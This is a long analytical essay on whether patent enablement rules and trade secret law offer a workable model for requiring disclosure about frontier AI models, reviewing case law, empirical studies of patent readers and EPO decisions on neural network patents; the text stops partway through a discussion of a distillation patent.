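# Patent disclosure and trade secrecy as models for frontier AI transparency rules

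## Patents, trade secrets and the argument for AI disclosure

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Governments grant patents to inventors who publish how their inventions work. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects against theft and breach of confidence, but only as long as its owner keeps it hidden. Most industries use both. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, rely heavily on secrecy, but lawmakers have begun to require them to publish some of what they know about building and safety-testing those models. Supporters of such rules sometimes cite patents as a precedent because patents let companies reveal technical knowledge and still profit from it.

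How good a precedent that is depends on what an inventor hands over, who can use it, and what the inventor gets in return.

### From application to expiry

The word "patent" is short for "letters patent", which means open letters, as the law article *Contextualizing Disclosure* explains. The openness comes in stages.

A company that wants to patent a process, such as a way to grow very large crystals for radiation detectors, should keep the process secret until it files an application. In Europe, an inventor's own earlier publication can destroy the novelty that a patent requires, while US law allows a one-year grace period. Brookings' 2011 op-ed *Balancing Disclosure, Protection of Trade Secrets, and Patentability* explains this difference for companies planning their filings.

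The main part of the application is the specification, which describes the process and explains how to carry it out. It ends with the claims, numbered sentences that each define something others may not do without permission. A claim for the crystal process might cover cooling a certain molten salt at a rate within a certain range. The rest of the specification would give the furnace design, the purity of the raw material, the temperatures and perhaps one or two working examples. The company teaches the public how to carry out the process in exchange for the right that the claims define.

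The U.S. Code's *Confidential status of applications; publication of patent applications* (2011) normally requires the US patent office (USPTO) to keep an application confidential until 18 months after the earliest filing date, then publish it promptly. The United States adopted this timetable late. In 2000, the USPTO announced that it would start publishing applications filed from 29 November of that year, before deciding whether to grant a patent. In return for the earlier exposure, inventors could now collect reasonable royalties from people who used the invention while the application was pending.

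The publication rule has exceptions. Applicants can ask the US patent office not to publish if they aren't seeking a patent in any country that publishes applications at 18 months. They can also prevent publication by withdrawing the application in time. If they filed a less detailed description abroad, they can have the US office publish a copy redacted to match it. The office also cannot publish an application if doing so would harm national security, so officials can withhold dangerous technical text even within the patent system.

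Meanwhile, an examiner decides whether to grant the patent. Under US law, the invention must be a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter, and it must be new, useful and not obvious. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, the average wait from filing to grant is 20 months. At that pace, the public can read the specification about two months before the patent is granted.

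A patent now lasts about 20 years from filing. During that time, anyone may read the specification, but using the claimed process requires permission. Once the patent expires, anyone may use the process. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the US Supreme Court majority that the government pays "the high price of 17 years of exclusive use", the term at that time, in return for disclosure, because readers of the patent will get ideas from it immediately and the public will inherit the invention later.

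### How much a specification must teach

Patent law sets a standard for how much an inventor must disclose. In the United States, section 112(a) of title 35 of the U.S. Code requires the specification to explain how to make and use the invention "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that a person skilled in the field could do so. Lawyers call this requirement enablement. The skilled person is a hypothetical ordinary practitioner who knows what people in the trade know and can do some routine trial and error, but should not have to launch a research project. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention imposes essentially the same requirement, which European lawyers call sufficiency of disclosure. The application must be "sufficiently clear and complete" for a skilled person to carry out the invention.

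Under the case law summarized in the European Patent Office's *Sufficiency of disclosure*, the disclosure must be sufficient on the filing date, so an applicant cannot fill a gap with something learned later. Examiners read the application as a whole, including its examples, and assume the skilled person has the common general knowledge of the field, so the crystal company need not explain how a furnace works. It must describe at least one way of carrying out the process, but that is enough only if it lets the reader perform the invention across the whole range claimed. A company that has grown crystals of one salt but claims the method for every salt must explain how to make it work for all of them.

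American law adds a separate requirement, called written description, that the specification show the inventor possessed what the claims cover. The US appeals court for patents confirmed in *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010) that this is distinct from enablement. Suppose a chemist describes in a patent application a method general enough to make thousands of related compounds. Years later, one of those compounds turns out to cure a disease, and the chemist tries to claim it under the old application. The text enabled the compound, because a skilled reader could have used it to make the compound. But nothing in the text singled that compound out, and the chemist had not invented it in any useful sense.

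US inventors must also describe the "best mode", the best way they know of carrying out the invention. According to the USPTO's manual, the rule guards against people who want a patent without full disclosure, for instance by disclosing their second-best version and keeping the best for themselves. Congress kept the requirement in its 2011 patent reform but removed the main penalty, so inventors no longer lose a patent for failing to disclose the best mode.

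### The trade secret alternative

No office examines or registers trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for the trade-secret chapter of title 18 sets two conditions for information to count as one. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means. Almost any business or technical information can qualify, including a single formula or piece of code. The European Union's Directive (EU) 2016/943 (2016) has much the same test in three parts: people in the relevant circles do not generally know the information or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

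*Kewanee* shows how trade secret protection works in practice. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on a synthetic crystal for detecting ionizing radiation and produced one less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. It had not patented its processes, but its employees had promised by contract not to disclose them. Some of those employees left and formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which began in August 1969 and by April 1970 had grown a 17-inch crystal, taking eight months to do what had taken Harshaw seventeen years. A trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed, until the information became public or they obtained it legitimately. The Supreme Court restored that order, holding that federal patent law left room for state trade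 secret laws.

Unlike a patent, Harshaw's trade secret protection had no fixed term. Such protection continues for as long as the information remains valuable and secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy*. Justice Thurgood Marshall considered this unlimited duration "clearly superior" to a patent's 17 years for an inventor who means to use the invention rather than license it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2026) question how unlimited it is, because rivals usually end a secret's useful life by working it out for themselves. They add that the law more or less depends on this happening at a pace that reflects what the invention cost, and they doubt that it does for automated systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants. A competitor can buy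 a crystal and study it, but a decision system's output is scattered over thousands of individual cases, and the operator may be the only one with the data needed to build another.

Trade secret law leaves rivals free to discover the same information themselves, whereas a patent binds even a person who invents the same thing independently. Burger described patent law as a "barrier" and trade secret law as a "sieve". Trade secret law applies to people who took the information by improper means or broke a duty to keep it secret, as Harshaw's former employees did, and to people who knowingly got it from them. US law expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from improper means. The European directive likewise creates no exclusive right in secret know-how, though it lets a seller restrict reverse engineering by contract where national law allows.

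A patent holder has already published the invention, so there is nothing left to leak. The owner of a trade secret can sue someone who steals it, but no court can make the information secret again once it is generally known. Sidney Wright notes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that protection ends as soon as secrecy is lost, even through a data breach or the owner's own mistake. A law that makes an AI developer publish a trade secret therefore ends the legal protection for that information against everyone, including competitors. The European directive does not affect rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities or the public for reasons of public interest.

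Given such different terms, Burger thought the possibility that anyone with a patentable invention would choose secrecy was "remote indeed". Marshall disagreed, and suspected that Harshaw had done so. He voted with the majority anyway, because he read the patent statutes as offering inventors a limited monopoly in exchange for disclosure. In his reading, Congress had not tried to push inventors into accepting by taking away the option of secrecy, and US courts do not have to ask why an inventor declined.

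Many companies use both patents and secrecy, since a product has more than one part. The crystal maker could patent the detector, which any customer can take apart, and keep the furnace process secret, since nobody can work it out from a finished crystal. The law limits using both for a single invention. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), which JIPEL discusses, a chemical company had used a process in secret and sold the resulting product for more than a year before applying for patents on the process. The appeals court held that those sales barred the patents. A company may start with secrecy and move to a patent, but it cannot sell the product for years while keeping the process secret and then claim a full patent term on that process.

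### What a rule could ask about a frontier model

A disclosure rule also has to name the parts of a frontier model it covers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes the making of a large model as a production line. The developer collects and filters data, then cuts the text into the small units the model processes. In pre-training, by far the broadest stage, the model learns general patterns from an enormous dataset. Mid-training adapts it to particular subjects and tasks. Post-training shapes how it behaves, partly by rewarding the kind of answers that human raters prefer. The paper also places audits at this stage, along with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer then makes the model cheaper to run, releases it as a product and monitors it.

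Six aspects of a model and its development are natural subjects for a disclosure rule. The architecture is the kinds of layers in the network, how many there are and how they connect. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model outputs. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough hardware can run the model without training anything. The training data is the material the model learned from. The training recipe is the set of choices about how to turn data into weights, such as the mixture and order of the data and the settings and methods used at each stage. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, which some laws use to define a frontier model. The safety tests include what the developer checked for, how it checked and what it found.

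Wright counts training data, architecture, tuning methods and knowledge of which approaches failed among the things that give an AI company its edge. A patent specification has to describe what works but not what failed, even though a competitor might pay a good deal for that information.

A rule can require more or less detail about each part of a model's development. Tomei and colleagues want developers to report where their training data came from and how they collected and labelled it. They also propose quarterly figures on computing spending, divided between the training stages, safety work and running the finished model, and reports on the scale, frequency and outcomes of adversarial testing. An investor could use this information to compare two developers, but a competitor could not use it to rebuild either developer's model, nor is the proposal meant to make that possible. A rule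 that closely followed patent law would require developers to disclose the training recipe in enough detail for another laboratory to follow it.

### The argument from patents

Tomei and colleagues argue that insurers, auditors, large customers and investors can push AI developers towards safer conduct, alongside ordinary regulation, if these groups have standardised information. AI companies guard their methods closely, but Tomei and colleagues argue that transparency and protection can coexist, and offer patents as the example. They say patent law around the world requires documentation good enough for qualified practitioners to replicate an invention, and gives temporary exclusivity in exchange. They cite Article 83 for the replication standard and call patents "balanced disclosure mechanisms".

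The paper states the argument clearly but offers little evidence for it. Article 83 establishes what applicants must disclose, but it does not show whether they comply. The paper's source for the balance is the Brookings op-ed, which is mostly advice to companies on the patent reform then before Congress. The op-ed says that a fuller description makes a patent safer but increases the risk of giving trade secrets away to competitors. It does not measure how well companies or the public fare under this tradeoff.

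Its second example is the pharmaceutical industry. By the paper's figures, worldwide spending on drug research rose from $5 billion in 1980 to more than $300 billion in 2023, while companies went on publishing their trial methods, regulatory milestones and development timelines. Tomei and colleagues conclude that AI developers could likewise publish risk categories, compliance milestones and protocols for reducing risk without giving up their proprietary algorithms. They call this process disclosure, as opposed to technical specifications. But patent applicants have to provide technical specifications, so the patent example supports publishing how a technology works, while the pharmaceutical one supports publishing how a company tests it. A lawmaker could accept either argument without the other. Drug companies can also be fairly open about trials because a patent already protects the drug.

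To get from the patent system to a rule for frontier models, an advocate needs four premises.

1. Patents disclose enough for replication. A skilled person can rebuild the invention from the specification.
2. Developers can disclose a frontier model to the same standard.
3. Developers will accept disclosure as inventors do, or governments can make them.
4. What developers disclose is what safety oversight needs.

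If all four assumptions hold, a publication rule based on the patent system would produce usable technical knowledge about frontier models at a cost the industry can afford, and that knowledge would help the people responsible for safety.

Premise 1 is a claim about how patents work in practice. Courts rely on it when they justify patents as a reward for disclosure, but *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (Ouellette, 2012) reports that legal scholars have long doubted it. If the premise is false, a legislature could still write a stricter disclosure rule for AI than patent law has achieved for any other technology, but it could not cite patents as proof that such a rule works.

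Premise 2 concerns the object being disclosed. Patent law developed around machines, chemicals and industrial processes, which a skilled person can usually make from words and drawings. When a written description might not be enough, section 114 of title 35 lets the US patent office require a physical model, or specimens if the invention is a composition of matter. Whether another laboratory could produce an equivalent AI model from a written account of a training run is partly a technical question, but it also depends on how close a copy must be to count as the same invention.

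The third premise combines two different claims. Inventors disclose in exchange for a monopoly, and those who don't want that exchange can keep their secret, as Harshaw did. A disclosure law for AI offers no monopoly. Tomei and colleagues suggest that, instead, developers who can show that they have reduced their risks should attract capital, get better terms and win more contracts. That might be enough for some kinds of information, but probably not for a training recipe. The alternative is compulsion, which the patent comparison supports less well because Marshall's point was that patent law does not compel anyone to disclose. Cofone and Strandburg make a separate case for it. They argue that secrecy deserves protection only so far as innovators need it to recover their investment, and that a head start or another form of intellectual property will often be enough. They think regulators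 can ordinarily require disclosure of training-data characteristics and key design parameters without harming innovation.

Premise 4 depends on who reads the disclosure. Patent disclosure is meant for one reader, the skilled person who wants to make the invention. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish several audiences for information about an automated system. The people it makes decisions about want to know how it treats them, the wider public wants to know whether it works well, and competitors want to copy or improve it. Each audience needs different information, and a regulator can tailor what it releases to each. Safety oversight adds other readers, such as an inspector who has to verify that a developer ran the tests it reports and that the results support its conclusions. This doesn't require building anything. The inspector might learn very little about those tests from a training recipe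 complete enough to satisfy a patent examiner, while a rival laboratory could use the recipe to train the model.

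## Do patents teach enough to reproduce an invention?

Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a legal scholar who trained as a physicist, surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers about patents and described the results on IPWatchdog, a patent law website. Of the respondents, 64% had read patents. Among those who read them for scientific information rather than for legal reasons, 60% had found something useful. Only 38% of patent readers thought the patents they had read were reproducible, though the enablement rule requires this of every patent.

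The 38% figure reflects what about 135 people in one field thought of the text, not the results of trying to follow it. One commenter on the article objected that a researcher from a neighbouring specialty does not count as the skilled person under patent law, and may not understand a text that a specialist could use. As a partial check, Ouellette and some former colleagues from nanotechnology examined particular patents themselves. They too found that many lacked details they would have needed to reproduce the invention, but they also found useful technical information that was not in the scientific journals.

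Journals may set a lower standard for disclosure than they seem to. One of Ouellette's respondents trusted patents more than papers, saying that academics "purposely remove essential steps" from what they publish. Another had found sample-preparation recipes that appeared only in patents.

Older surveys that asked companies how patents compare with other ways of learning about technology got quite different answers. *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* (Chien, 2016) compares several of them. In a 1987 survey of 650 publicly traded firms, patents ranked sixth out of seven sources, below hiring people and taking products apart. Small and medium-sized British firms ranked them eighth out of nine. American manufacturers in the 1990s ranked them third, after publications and informal exchange, while Japanese manufacturers ranked them first. Among academic scientists, a late-2004 survey of biomedical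 researchers by John Walsh and colleagues, described in The Scientist's *Tying Up Science*, found that only 5% of bench scientists regularly checked for patents related to their work.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between fields. Ouellette's later paper, *Who reads patents?* (2017), found that researchers in biotechnology and chemistry turn to patents for technical information more than researchers in other fields do. Chien cites a survey in which inventors in the United States, Europe and Asia estimated how much time patent information had saved them. The median was 5.9 hours, but the average was 36 hours in organic chemistry and one hour in digital communication.

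Part of the explanation is legal. Courts demand more detail in chemistry and biology, which they treat as unpredictable because a small change to a molecule can produce a very different result. They treat computing as predictable and accept a high-level description, on the theory that an ordinary programmer can fill in the rest. Chemists can also find the patents they need in the databases they already use. And a drug company usually files for a patent years before regulators let it sell the drug, so in the meantime competitors have no product to study and have to read the patent.

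### Why specifications leave things out

A specification has to serve engineers, who want to know how the invention works, and lawyers, examiners and judges, who want to know how much the patent covers. Fromer (2009), in *Patent Disclosure*, argues that the legal readers' needs usually take priority. Courts use the specification to interpret the claims, so a precise statement can narrow the patent. If the crystal company writes that it cools its salt by half a degree an hour, a judge may read its claim as limited to about that rate, so vaguer wording is safer. Fromer gives a computing example, a specification that refers to "known algorithms" for a calculation without giving one, which the law permits. Chien quotes a patent that describes a slice of bread as "a first bread layer having a first perimeter surface".

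The enablement rule ought to push the other way, since a broader claim needs a fuller explanation. That depends on somebody enforcing it.

Applicants also file early, because the law rewards whoever reaches the patent office first. They apply while the work is still preliminary, often before there is a product, and today they need not have built anything. Chien recounts that fifteenth-century Venice granted patents on devices that already worked, and that the early US patent office collected small-scale models for about half of the patents it issued. Applicants had stopped sending models by 1880, and in 1908 the Supreme Court confirmed that an inventor could hold a patent without ever putting the invention to use. Because the specification is written so early, it leaves out what engineers learn later while getting the invention to work reliably and at scale. Yet when Ouellette asked researchers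 what they found most useful in patents, they named practical details, such as the choice of equipment and step-by-step protocols.

Other knowledge is never written down. Companies in the chemical-process industry license patented processes to one another, and Fromer notes that the licensee often receives information that the patent lacks. Anyone can read the patent for free, so if licensees also pay for know-how, that is decent evidence that the text is not enough. Engineers in Silicon Valley pass on similar knowledge in conversation and by changing jobs. Bicron also had help from former Harshaw employees. These channels mostly serve insiders because, unlike established firms, newcomers and firms in poorer countries usually have nothing to trade for a rival's know-how.

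A court applying the best-mode rule asked whether the inventor, on the filing date, had a preferred way of carrying out the invention, and if so, whether the specification described it well enough for a skilled reader to use. An inventor who had no preference could not break the rule. Japan, China and India have comparable requirements. The first part of the test depends on what the inventor privately believed, which an outsider can establish only with access to the company's people and records. Complaints that this was too burdensome to litigate led Congress to drop the penalty in 2011, so companies accused of infringement no longer have a reason to look for a hidden best method. Chien is surprised that the change caused so little controversy. Patent examiners cannot take over this search, because they have only the application, and an application that omits the best method looks much like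 one that includes it.

Examiners also don't run experiments to see whether an invention works as described. They judge from the documents, and the burden is on them to explain why a disclosure is inadequate, rather than on the applicant to show that it is adequate. The examiners Ouellette spoke to preferred to focus on prior art, the earlier publications and products that might show an invention is not new. She sympathised, writing that even with a doctorate in physics, there were very few inventions for which she could confidently say how much experimentation a reader would face.

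The records fit that account. According to Chien, examiners rejected bioinformatics applications for lack of enablement less often than on any other ground, and for data-processing applications it was the second least common ground. Defendants in US patent suits in 2008 and 2009 seldom raised it either. In 1,144 court decisions on disclosure between 1982 and 2012, software patents other than those on business methods fared worse than the rest, so examiners had let through at least some inadequate specifications, though the low rejection rate could still mean that most were good enough. Fromer thinks the US patent office regularly grants patents that fall short of the standard. Since most patents never reach a court, she would let people challenge the adequacy of a disclosure without first being sued for infringement.

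Lawyers also often advise researchers not to read patents, because US courts can triple the damages against a company that infringes deliberately, and knowing about the patent makes a court more likely to find that the infringement was deliberate. Fromer counts this among the patent system's main failures, but surveys suggest that it matters less than she feared. Only 3 of the 211 nanotechnology researchers appeared to be avoiding patents for this reason, and Ouellette again found few such people in 2017. A commenter on Ouellette's IPWatchdog article objected that anyone who knew enough to worry about deliberate infringement would also know not to admit it.

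### What changed when patents became easier to read

Surveys depend on people knowing where their ideas came from. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by measuring what inventors did after events that made patents easier to read.

Before the internet, inventors who wanted to search the full text of US patents had to go to the patent office's headquarters or to a designated patent library. In 1975 there were 20 of these libraries, most of them in the industrial Midwest and on the eastern seaboard. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state, which it achieved in 1997. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared patenting within 15 miles of 45 of the new patent libraries with patenting around 267 other libraries, which held federal government documents but had no patent collection. In the five years after a patent library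 opened, the area around it produced an extra 3.2 patents a year per 100,000 people, an increase of about 18%. Other comparison groups gave figures between 8% and 20%. Between 15 and 50 miles from the library, the effect was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The order in which the patent libraries opened makes it less likely that they were placed where invention was about to take off anyway. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, had patent libraries before San Francisco did, and some librarians said they were drawn to join partly by the annual training session in Washington. Patenting around the two groups of libraries had also followed similar trends in the years before the patent libraries opened.

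A second worry is harder to dismiss. A library might have increased patenting by teaching people what they could patent, without teaching them any technology. Furman and colleagues cannot entirely exclude this, but two of their findings count against it. The increase was strongest in chemistry, where patents are most informative, and it came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the region but already used in patents from elsewhere. That is what one would expect if local inventors were learning other people's ideas from the documents. In an earlier version of the paper, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) reported that the advantage disappeared once the internet arrived and people could read patents without visiting a library.

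The other occasion was the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, which created the US 18-month publication rule. Before that, applications stayed secret until the patent was granted, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate opposing the change and warning that it would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions.

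Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested the law's effect using pairs of patents on the same invention. They collected 316,563 US patents from applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a "twin" at the European Patent Office. Europe had published applications at 18 months since the 1970s, so the law led to earlier publication of the US twin without changing the timing for the European one. Because both twins describe the same invention, differences in quality between inventions cannot explain a change in the gap between the twins. According to the journal version (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023), the law sped up US publication by about a year and a half.

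After the law took effect, US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, relative to their European counterparts. The increase was 5.7% over five years, and over three years the count was lower. The wait for the first citations fell by 25 to 29%. Some of that drop is automatic, because Hegde and colleagues measured the wait from the filing date and nobody can cite a document before it is public.

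Citations are an imperfect sign of learning. Examiners add some of them, and Fromer cites research in which most inventors had not heard of the related patents until they had finished their own invention. Hegde and colleagues also compared patents without relying on citations. They used the technical categories that patent offices assign to compare each patent with those that other applicants filed one and a half to three years later. Loosely related patents became more alike, by about 12% at the middle of the range, while the most similar ones became about 2% less alike. A natural reading is that inventors borrowed from neighbouring work and avoided repeating what others had already done. The evidence for avoidance is weaker, because the drop among the closest patents did not appear when Hegde and colleagues measured similarity from the text instead of the categories.

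Before the law, patents took much longer to appear in some fields than in others. The average wait was 48 months in digital transmission and 19 in a category that covers wigs and artificial flowers. The law therefore changed the wait most for companies that patented in the slow fields. Publicly listed companies increased their research and development spending by about 4% for each additional 16 months or so by which the law brought publication forward. Before the law, spending at the most and least affected companies had followed similar trends. The increase doesn't support the laureates' fear that earlier publication would discourage invention.

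Applicants did not seem to mind publication much. Hegde and colleagues cite an earlier study by Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde, which found that only about 8% of applicants used the opt-out, which was available only for inventions not patented abroad. Among applicants who could opt out, about 85% let the patent office publish. The share choosing secrecy ranged by field from almost none in chain-making to as much as a quarter in some kinds of electric circuit. Hegde and colleagues found that earlier publication had a larger effect on citations in fields where more applicants preferred secrecy.

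The opt-out figures don't cover companies that never applied for a patent, which are the ones with the most to hide. The figures may also reflect weak disclosure, since an applicant whose specification reveals little has less reason to object to early publication.

### Useful without being a recipe

The surveys and the natural experiments measure different things. Ouellette asked readers whether they could rebuild the invention from the patent. Furman, Hegde and their colleagues measured whether inventors did anything differently when they could read patents sooner or more easily. Inventors can learn a good deal from a patent without being able to reproduce the invention.

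Suppose a rival crystal maker reads that Harshaw has grown a 17-inch crystal by slow cooling from a melt. The text leaves out the cooling schedule and the purity of the salt, but the rival still learns that a crystal of that size is possible, which nobody had shown before, and that slow cooling is worth pursuing. Without knowing the full method, it can drop its own plan to grow the crystal some other way, or decide it is too late to compete and put its money into a different detector. Such decisions could explain the pattern that Hegde and colleagues found, with more borrowing from a distance and less overlap close by. They could also explain the modest savings that inventors reported in the survey Chien cites. Saving 36 hours spares a chemist some dead ends and literature searches, but not a research programme.

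How easily people can find a document also matters, perhaps as much as what it contains. The European twins in Hegde and colleagues' study were already public at 18 months, and about 85% of them were in English, so American inventors could have read them. Yet publishing the same invention in the United States still raised citations, which suggests that many inventors were not looking abroad. The effect was larger when the foreign twin was Japanese. It almost vanished for applications that had gone through the international system, which publishes them in a single collection used by patent offices everywhere.

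Premise 1 is therefore not true of patents in general. It comes closest to the truth in chemistry, where courts demand exact detail and readers know where to look, and seems weakest in computing. Advocates of AI disclosure can still argue that publishing an incomplete technical account spreads useful knowledge and need not reduce investment in research. The evidence for this more modest premise is fairly good.

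If a legislature wants outsiders to be able to rebuild a model, copying the enablement standard into an AI statute will not be enough. Patent law has long had that standard, yet most of the nanotechnology researchers who read patents would not say that they teach enough to reproduce the invention. Someone would have to test the disclosures, for example by having an independent team try to follow them. Ouellette proposes a less burdensome measure for patents, a duty on the patent holder to answer good-faith questions from skilled researchers who are trying to reproduce the invention. An AI developer would also need to face a real penalty for withholding its best method, a penalty US patent holders no longer face. It would have to update its disclosure as it learned more, because a description of a frontier model written before training ended would omit much of what made the model work.

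If the aim is only to spread knowledge, the patent record is more encouraging, but all of it comes from inventors who had exclusive rights or hoped to get them. Those rights lead inventors to share some of what they know. Rantanen's *Peripheral Disclosure* points to information that inventors release outside the patent document and would not release without a patent. Chien likewise argues that a patent frees its owner to discuss the invention and sell the know-how behind it. A developer that has to publish but gets no exclusive right in return has little reason to disclose more than the minimum. Ouellette thinks governments grant patents to encourage invention rather than to obtain disclosure, but may as well ask for a useful description in return.

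The evidence also suggests that a summary too thin to copy from can still help a developer's rivals. Rivals in Hegde and colleagues' data appear to have changed course in response to documents describing inventions that many readers could not have reproduced. A competitor that learns which of three training methods a laboratory chose can skip trying the other two, even if it still has to work out the settings itself.

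## What patent law asks of a neural network

Premise 2 is that developers can disclose a frontier model in enough detail to meet the patent standard. Patent offices and their appeal boards have spent several years deciding how much an applicant must explain about a neural network, and their decisions show what that standard requires in practice.

### How much experimentation is too much

Every patent specification leaves some work to the reader, but US law does not allow it to require "undue experimentation". *Disclosing the undisclosable* (Rao and Hopfinger, 2026) lists the eight factors courts use to decide whether experimentation is undue, which are named after *In re Wands*, a 1988 appeal about antibodies. Two are the nature of the invention and the breadth of the claims. Three more are the state of earlier technology in the field, the skill of an ordinary practitioner and how predictable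 results are. The other three are how much direction the specification gives, whether it includes working examples and how much experimenting it leaves to do.

The US Supreme Court addressed broad patent claims in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had developed antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and blocking it. Its specification gave the exact make-up of 26 antibodies, but Amgen claimed every antibody that attached to certain spots on the protein and blocked it, which might be millions. To find the rest, a reader would have to generate new candidates or alter known antibodies, then test the results. The Court unanimously held that these instructions were little more than a research assignment. "The more one claims, the more one must enable," Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote. A few examples might have been enough if Amgen had also identified a common feature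 that readers could use to tell which antibodies would work.

Patent claims to neural networks often take the same form as Amgen's. An applicant who claims "a neural network trained to predict wear" names a result and leaves the reader to find the networks that achieve it.

European law reaches a similar result by focusing on gaps in the disclosure. *Shedding light on the black box*, by the patent attorneys Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl, divides an AI developer's choices into the model, the training data and procedure, and the accompanying settings. Article 83 does not require the applicant to specify all of them. The applicant can omit a choice if a skilled person could fill the gap with general knowledge and still get the effect promised in the patent, for example because the obvious choice would work.

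The reader does not have to get an identical result either. The EPO (2019) cites a 1980s decision that an applicant's worked example need not be exactly repeatable. That helps applicants in AI, because running the same code on the same data twice can produce two different models, as Rao and Hopfinger point out.

### Blood pressure: which patients, which data?

In *T 0161/18* (2020), the European Patent Office's examiners had refused a patent on a method of measuring how much blood the heart pumps, and the applicant appealed to the office's Boards of Appeal. The method started with a blood pressure curve taken from an artery far from the heart. A neural network converted the curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, and a further calculation gave the heart's output.

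The applicant's only description of the training was that the data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health, so that the network would not become too specialised. The board found this insufficient because the applicant had not said which input data were suitable or supplied even one suitable dataset. A skilled person therefore could not repeat the training.

That gap also counted against the application on the separate requirement that an invention not be obvious. The applicant argued that the network accounted for resonance in the arteries between the aorta and the point of measurement. The board rejected this argument because the application described no training that would achieve it. The application said that the network learns its weights, but every neural network does that. A 2001 conference paper had also used a neural network for the same conversion.

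In *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, Hagel, a French patent specialist, calls the decision a milestone and believes it was the first to reject an AI application for this reason. The decision is less solid than that suggests, because the board raised the objection itself and the applicant never answered it. Hagel also reports that the board's preliminary letter had objected to missing details about the network's layers and how it adjusts its weights. The final decision dropped those points and relied on the training data alone.

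The decision leaves open how much an applicant must say about the training data. Bhattacharyya, Distefano and colleagues (2023), in *Examining U.S. and Europe Patent Disclosure for AI Inventions*, read the European cases as requiring a description of the data detailed enough for someone to repeat the training, but not the dataset itself. Hagel would accept an account of how to choose and process the sources. He compares this with software patents, where applicants sometimes used to include their source code. Later, they only had to describe the program in enough detail for a programmer to write the code.

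### Furnace wear: a model in name only

Steelworks line the vessels that hold molten metal with heat-resistant material, which wears away. The patent at issue in *T 1669/21* (2024), a decision of the EPO Boards of Appeal, covered a method of calculating that wear. The user would collect data about the lining, the metal and the production process, along with the thickness of the walls after use. The user would then create a "computational model" from these data and fit it to the measurements by regression. The EPO had granted the patent, but a challenger got it revoked, and the owner appealed.

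The owner reasonably argued that rapid advances in machine learning had made building a suitable model common knowledge, and it submitted textbooks and a free programming library as evidence. It added that a steel specialist would know which measurements affect wear and would not need to understand how, since a learning system learns the relationship in training and gives little weight to inputs that don't matter.

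The board first found that the term "computational model" also covered an ordinary formula with coefficients fitted to data. The patent contained no example of such a formula and no indication of what it might look like, and it failed on that ground alone. The board still considered machine learning, and disagreed with the owner on three points.

The first was the choice of model. The patent mentioned a neural network in a single subsidiary claim and did not say how its nodes connect, what each node computes or how the network learns. The textbooks and the library showed that many kinds of model exist and what generally suits a given type of problem, but not what predicting furnace wear requires.

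The inputs were no clearer. The claim called for "material properties" and "metallurgical parameters", categories that each cover many possible measurements. Some of those change during production, and the patent did not say whether to record the whole course of a temperature, its average or its final value. To try one combination, a reader would have to take the measurements, build and train a model, and check it. The board accepted for the sake of argument that training filters out useless inputs. But training cannot make up for an important input that nobody recorded, and without a worked example there was no evidence that the listed categories included everything important.

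The training data was another problem. The patent owner said records from normal operation would be enough. But steelworks try to keep their processes constant, so these records contain little variation, and a model trained on them might learn chance correlations. Even if training succeeded, the model could not predict the effect of changing something the steelworks had never varied, though the claim covered such predictions too.

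The board wanted a reproducible example with particular inputs, a defined output, a particular model and a training method, and some reason to believe that it worked. The owner had supplied the general idea of linking inputs to outputs through a "black box" and assumed it would work. The case was far from borderline, and Reddie & Grose's *More guidance from EPO on sufficiency requirements for AI patent applications* (2024) cautions that the decision is not a definitive rule on what AI applicants must disclose.

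One good example may not be enough to support a broad claim. Plasseraud IP describes an appeal over a patent on inferring the properties of waste from images of a waste pit, which could help an operator control an incinerator. The board said the patent would have failed even if the original application had included the detailed example its owner relied on, because readers still could not have carried out the invention across everything claimed.

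### Google and the smaller model

Google's application in *T 1425/21* (2024), a decision of the EPO Boards of Appeal, is closer to the work of frontier developers. It concerned distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one so that it can run with less memory.

Suppose a large model classifies pictures. For each picture it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every possible class $i$, then turns the scores into probabilities $q_i$:

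$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The constant $T$ is called the temperature. If the raw scores for "cat", "dog" and "car" are 5, 3 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%. At a temperature of 5 they become 49%, 33% and 18%. The higher temperature makes it easier to see that the large model scores "dog" well above "car", and the small model learns from those softer probabilities. After training, the temperature goes back down so that the small model gives sharper answers.

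A paper from 2000 had already reported training a compact network to imitate a group of networks. Google therefore relied on its smaller model's memory savings and on the use of temperature. Its claim was not limited to any particular pair of models or type of classification.

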